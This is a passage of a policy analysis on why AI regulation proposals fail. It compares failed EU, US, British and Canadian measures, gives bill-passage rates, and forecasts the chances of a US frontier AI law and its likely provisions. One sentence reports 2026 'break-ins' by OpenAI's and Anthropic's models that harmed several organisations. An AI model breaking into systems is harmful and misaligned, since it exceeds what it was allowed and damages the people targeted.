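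Academics disagree about what companies want from regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and warns that legislators invite this when they rush to regulate new technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. The laws that passed fit the second account better. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all put their strictest duties on the largest developers or models and lighter ones on small rivals. The licensing agency that Sam Altman proposed would have been closer to Stigler's prediction, but it never became a bill.

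Lobbying continued after the AI Act passed. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported accusations that large companies had weakened the code explaining how to comply with the Act's rules for AI models. Kroet also reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) compared the Commission's plans to simplify digital law with companies' position papers and found close similarities. But officials who already wanted fewer rules could have made similar proposals without companies persuading them.

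### When existing law is enough

Opponents of almost every measure argued that existing law already covered the problem. That argument is well supported when someone names the law and shows how a victim would get a remedy under it. The Expert Group did this for a self-driving car accident and showed that electronic personhood would add nothing for the person the car hit.

France's claim that its judges could already order evidence and presume causation was also a finding, but it applied only to France. Frattone contrasts a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a private company keep its credit-scoring formula secret with a 2020 judgment in The Hague against a system used to target welfare fraud investigations. An applicant who wants to see how software scored her may therefore succeed in one country and fail in another.

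The argument that the Product Liability Directive made the AI Liability Directive superfluous was true for only some victims, since a rejected job applicant, for example, could not use the product rules. Insurers replied that such losses would not be central to future claims, but this was a prediction rather than a legal argument, and neither side had the figures to test it.

A demand for more evidence can also be a way to delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that opponents of regulation used in earlier policy debates. It points out that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks. Those ties are a reason to check the article's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Newsom's demand for evidence, however, led to a report and a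 law within a year.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American federal judge Frank Easterbrook compared a special law of cyberspace to a course on the law of horses. A student who read only cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them would miss the general rules of contract and tort that decide those cases. He also thought legislators were especially likely to make mistakes while technology was changing fast.

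Lawrence Lessig, then a Harvard law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that a technology can undermine an assumption behind a general rule. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop because the shopkeeper can see the customer. Website operators could not see their customers, so the same ban achieved little online unless lawmakers also considered how the technology identified people.

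The Product Liability Directive is a good example of Easterbrook's approach, since lawmakers extended a general rule to software. The data producer's right also partly fits his advice, though it may seem to contradict it. He recommended creating property rights where none existed so that people could bargain over them, and the Commission's idea would have done that. It failed because companies were already trading data, or declining to, for reasons that had little to do with ownership.

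Lessig's test is more useful for sorting the proposals. Machine data did not undermine any obvious assumption of contract law, and a robot that injures someone still has an owner or maker with money. Fault liability, however, assumes that a victim can find out what the defendant did wrong, and an opaque AI system may prevent that. Tort law also relies on compensation after the harm, and no developer could compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack. On this test, the AI Liability Directive and SB 1047 had a better case for special rules than the data right or electronic personhood. Both got further, but neither was enacted. Good legal reasons seem to have mattered more for turning an idea into a formal text than for getting that text passed into law.

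### Age, timing and attention

Political scientists have studied why EU proposals fail, though not AI proposals specifically. Reh, Bressanelli and Koop (2020), in *Responsive Withdrawal?*, analysed 1,288 proposals pending between 2006 and 2018. A proposal's age was the strongest predictor that the Commission would announce its withdrawal. Each additional year multiplied the odds by about 1.8, and the first or last year of a Commission's term multiplied them by almost five. Proposals that newspapers covered heavily were less likely to be withdrawn.

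The AI Liability Directive was in its third year as a proposal when von der Leyen's second Commission, then in its first year, listed it for withdrawal. On these estimates, its odds of being listed were about 16 times those of an otherwise identical new proposal in the middle of a term. The estimates may not hold after 2018, but they suggest that the Commission did not need an unusual reason, such as American pressure, to drop the directive. Left–right distance between the main decision-makers only weakly predicted withdrawal, but that measure would miss a dispute like this one, which was about national court procedure.

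*The imperfect agenda-setter* (Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge, 2017) argues that proposals fail more often when the Commission cannot tell whose vote will be decisive. The Commission was in that position in 2022 because governments could not say how much liability law they wanted until they had finished the AI Act and the product rules.

Both studies begin with formal proposals, so neither could have counted the data producer's right or electronic personhood. The Commission usually proposes what it expects lawmakers to accept, so many weak ideas fail before they could enter such a dataset.

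### The cases side by side

| Measure | Stage reached | Main cause of failure | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data producer's right | Public consultation | Doctrinal: no proven need, unclear holder | User access under the Data Act |
| Electronic personhood | Request by Parliament | Doctrinal: no source of money for victims | Duties on people and companies |
| AI Liability Directive | Formal proposal | Political: no majority of governments in sight | Revised Product Liability Directive, national law |
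| Canada's AI and Data Act | Committee | Political: early end of session, then a change of policy | Chatbot rules in Bill C-34, not yet law |
| British frontier AI bill | Promised, never published | Political: probably alignment with Washington | Voluntary testing |
| British copyright exception for AI training | Announced, dropped, then proposed again in weaker form | Industry: creative businesses opposed it | The existing exception for research |
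| California's SB 1047 | Passed, then vetoed | Industry: cost to developers | SB 53 |
| US ban on enforcing state AI laws | Passed the House | Political: states and some Republicans resisted | Executive order of December 2025 |

China's AI law is missing because the cabinet has returned to it and has never explained the delay.

Doctrinal causes appear only among ideas that never became a formal text, while politics or industry explains why everything that went further was abandoned. The clearest exception is the British frontier bill, which ministers abandoned for political reasons before publishing any text. Part of this pattern may come from the records. Scholars write articles about ideas, while bills produce lobbying letters, amendments and votes, so the evidence from each stage favors a different explanation.

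The paired comparisons have a similar weakness, because the two measures in a pair influenced each other. The Commission drafted the Data Act after seeing the ownership idea fail, and Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom's veto. Governments saw no need for the AI Liability Directive partly because the Product Liability Directive had succeeded.

Eight measures are also too few for statistics, and they were selected because they failed. A cause that appears in most of them, such as industry opposition, might be just as common among laws that passed. The AI Act's rules for AI models, for example, passed despite industry opposition. Most of the cases had several causes, so choosing the main one is a matter of judgement, and new evidence could change the choice. For example, if Tiemo Wölken wins access to the Commission's documents on the liability directive, they may show whether officials had counted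 the governments' votes or had simply been told to cut the list of pending laws.

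## What the record predicts for frontier AI bills

Most bills fail whatever their subject, so a long list of abandoned AI laws does not prove that AI is unusually hard to regulate. Judging that requires comparing AI bills with other bills.

### How often bills fail

In the US Congress, about 3% of bills become law. GovTrack, a website that follows federal legislation, puts the average over 26 Congresses at 5.8%, but only 3% passed under President Biden, according to a letter in The Washington Times. Rogers (2025), writing for the tracking company BillTrack50, counted 274 successes (2.3%) among the 11,815 bills of 2025, and many of the successes were ceremonial.

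Committee approval improves a bill's chances greatly. House and Senate committees approved about 7,900 bills in seven Congresses between 1995 and 2018, according to figures in Bipartisan Policy Center's *Healthy Congress Index* (2019). Those Congresses enacted about 2,500 laws, or 32 for every 100 approvals. This rate is rough because some laws never went through a committee, which inflates it, and committees in both chambers often approve versions of the same bill, which lowers it. Committees also differ widely in the share of bills they approve, as Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Activity* found for 1973 to 2000.

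State AI bills are enacted more often than the average bill in Congress. States enacted nearly 100 of more than 600 AI bills in 2024, or about 16%, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and 144 of 1,208 in 2025, or 12%, according to its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect private companies' use or development of AI, and found that 20 of 210 passed, or about 9%.

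Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reported in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills that year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July. That is about 7% of the bills introduced, although California and several other states were still in session. States had enacted 121 AI laws by the same date in 2025. The number of bills has grown much faster than the number of laws.

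State legislatures usually pass about a fifth of all their bills, so AI bills fail somewhat more often than others. Part of the difference probably comes from routine budget and local bills, which nearly always pass and raise the average.

In the EU, formal proposals fail much less often, since weak ideas rarely get that far, but the Commission still gave up on 23% of its pending proposals in its February 2025 round. Research on withdrawn proposals suggests that a proposal's age and the Commission's calendar matter more than its subject. The Commission has proposed two general AI laws. The AI Act passed and the AI Liability Directive failed, but two cases are too few to show whether AI proposals fail more often than others.

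### A forecast for the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on safety frameworks and audits for the largest developers, had not left committee by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Even if it had a 5% chance of committee approval in the month before it lapses, and then the usual 30% chance of becoming law, its overall chance would be 1.5% before counting any special obstacle. The Senate is no closer to passing a bill. Ted Cruz said in September that a committee could take up his own bill only after the election, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the talks as at a standstill.

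Lori Trahan published a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. If she introduces it in January, Congress will have until January 2029 to pass it.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approves the bill | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| An approved bill becomes law | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Adjustment for preemption | × 0.4 | × 0.6 | × 0.8 |
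| Adjustment for industry division | × 0.6 | × 0.8 | × 1 |
| Adjustment for overlap with existing law | × 0.7 | × 0.8 | × 1 |
| **Chance of enactment** | **1%** | **7%** | **19%** |

The central figure is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.069. The second row comes from the committee figures above, and the other rows are judgements. The estimate needs no reduction for time, since the new bill would have a full two years, though little is likely to pass in the last months before the 2028 presidential election.

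The average bill's chance of committee approval is far below 60%, but Trahan will be in the majority. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also reports that in June the House science committee approved a related bill by her partner Jay Obernolte, which would put the federal AI standards office into law.

Preemption gets the largest reduction because each side has already rejected the other's terms. According to a letter released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they would normally need. Republicans have little reason to vote for a bill that leaves state laws in place, and Trump has little reason to sign one.

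Industry division is a smaller threat to the bill. Some trade groups would oppose it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already supported a state law with audits. Overlap with existing rules could hurt or help the bill. Opponents can call a federal law redundant when three states and the White House Accord already cover the main developers, much as European governments argued that the Product Liability Directive was enough. But companies could also want one federal law to replace the three state ones.

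### Could a disaster or an election change this?

This forecast leaves out the possibility of a disaster in the next two years, and disasters have often led to laws that legislators could not agree on before. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been arguing over a stronger drug law since 1933, and it passed one in June 1938, requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 the news that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver. The bill became law and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

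Nuclear accidents had more mixed effects. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to notify each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the main changes were tighter rules from the existing regulator and a new inspection body that the industry set up itself.

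In both drug cases, people could trace the harm to one product, and a bill was already waiting. Congress now has draft AI bills waiting too, but the incidents of 2026 have not caused harm on that scale. The victims of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were organisations that most voters will never have heard of. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that warnings about AI were unlikely to move Congress before the election, and that the only plausible action was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

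Public support for regulating AI is much stronger than it was when SB 1047 failed. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). That question combined AI with data centres, though, so a voter angry about an electricity bill may have no view on safety audits. General support for guardrails also does not resolve the dispute over preemption.

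Members of the new majority are at least competing over AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper wants a select committee and a plan ready on the new leader's first day, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

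Past changes of control are less encouraging. Democrats led the Senate in 2023, when Schumer made AI a priority, but no frontier law followed. Hickok and Rotenberg blame him for conducting much of that work behind closed doors. According to the letter in The Washington Times, the share of bills that pass has hardly varied, even when one party has held both chambers and the presidency. Democrats will not hold all three.

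A major shock therefore matters more to the forecast than the election does. Suppose there is a 40% chance that, by January 2029, an AI system causes harm serious enough to dominate the news for weeks, and a 50% chance that Congress then passes a frontier law. If the chance of a law without a shock is 7%, the total is (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.07), or about 24%. With a 20% chance of a shock and a 30% chance of a law after it, the low estimate becomes 7%. With 60% and 70%, the high estimate becomes 50%. Most of the range comes from disagreement about shocks, which we cannot settle from the record of past bills.

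Published forecasts are less specific. LawAI wrote in June that the Great American AI Act might not pass soon because it was likely to face opposition from both parties. After the election, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) forecast that the patchwork of state laws would survive but described a federal standard as possible. Neither gave a probability.

### Europe, Britain and China

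A new EU law on AI liability would first need a proposal from the Commission, which has not promised one. The Commission has about a 25% chance of making one before its term ends in late 2029. Parliament and the Council would then have perhaps a 40% chance of passing it in time, well below the usual rate, because the governments that opposed the last text have not publicly changed their position. The overall chance of enactment by then is therefore about 10%. Overlap with existing law is a bigger obstacle than before, now that the revised Product Liability Directive is taking effect. The best argument for a new proposal would be growing differences between national laws, such as the rules Italy is writing.

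**Britain.** The main uncertainty is whether ministers will introduce a bill. Now that Jonathan Reynolds has rejected mandatory testing, the chance that they do so before the next general election, due by August 2029, is about 20%. Government bills rarely fail, and if this one had a 90% chance of passing, the chance of enactment would be about 18%. A federal law in the United States would raise that chance considerably, because ministers would no longer have to fear acting alone or offending Washington. The clause in the cybersecurity bill makes a separate law less urgent.

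**China.** China's AI law is the most likely of the three to be enacted, with about an even chance by January 2029. Once the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress takes up a draft, it nearly always passes it, usually after three readings. Enactment therefore depends mainly on whether the cabinet submits a draft in time, which has about a 60% chance of happening. If it does, the draft has an 80% chance of passing before the deadline. Divisions within industry matter little because companies have few public ways to block a bill. As in 2025, the main reason to wait is that the ministries already have rules in place.

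### What a frontier law would contain

If Congress passes a frontier law, it will almost certainly include disclosure and incident reporting. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois, the EU, and the sponsors of the main House bills have all accepted both. The percentages below are estimates of what a federal law would include if one passed.

| Provision | Chance | Closest existing rule |
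|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 95% | California's SB 53 |
| Incident reporting | 95% | California's SB 53 |
| Independent audits | 65% | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Government power to block a release | 25% | EU powers to restrict a model's sale |
| New liability for catastrophic harm | 15% | None |
| Licence before training a model | 5% | None |
| Legal personality for AI | Under 1% | None; several states forbid it |

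Audit requirements have gone from doubtful to likely since 2025, when California dropped them from SB 53. Nuala O'Connor, a former Walmart lawyer who works on technology governance, told Newsweek that there seemed to be bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly in the form of independent testing and reports on companies' safety frameworks. Connecticut took a small first step in 2026. According to Babwah Brennen, it adopted whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees but no incident reporting or audits.

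A power to block model releases is more likely to become law than liability because the executive branch already wants some version of it. Babwah Brennen notes that the Trump administration has restricted or delayed the release of advanced models on national security grounds. LawAI argued that the government should address such risks in a "transparent, legally sound" way, which would require Congress to define the power. The negotiators of the Senate draft had considered such a power.

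Liability bills can pass when they target people who misuse AI. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue those who knowingly make or distribute them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Such a bill has a clear victim and wrongdoer, and no large company would have to pay. Bills that make developers liable have none of these advantages until a catastrophe happens, so such a shock would change this row of the table more than any other.

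Legislators are moving against legal status for AI. Tennessee legislators voted 93 to 2 that AI is not a person, according to Intelligibberish's newsletter *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). Narrow rules on particular products are doing better. States considered more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14, in both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states.

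### Laws postponed after enactment

An AI law can also pass and then fail to take effect on time. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, required those who develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed its start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The governor then proposed to repeal and replace the act, according to DU-CAID (2026), and legislators significantly reduced its scope in their 2026 session. Babwah Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination that year.

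The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. A vendor of hiring software does not yet have to check its training data for bias under the Act.

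Rules for frontier models have more often taken effect on schedule. SB 53 and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models both did so in 2026. These rules cover a few rich companies, most of which had already published safety plans. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties would have covered thousands of ordinary employers, banks and software suppliers, who had more reason to seek a delay and more legislators they could lobby for one.

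The FRONTIER Act would require both disclosure and audits. The disclosure duties could start quickly, but the audits would have to wait for the Commerce Department to license auditors. The same dependence on unfinished official work delayed the EU's high-risk duties. If Congress has a 24% chance of passing a frontier law, a 65% chance of including audits in it and a two-in-three chance of keeping them to schedule, federal audits have about a 10% chance of starting on time.
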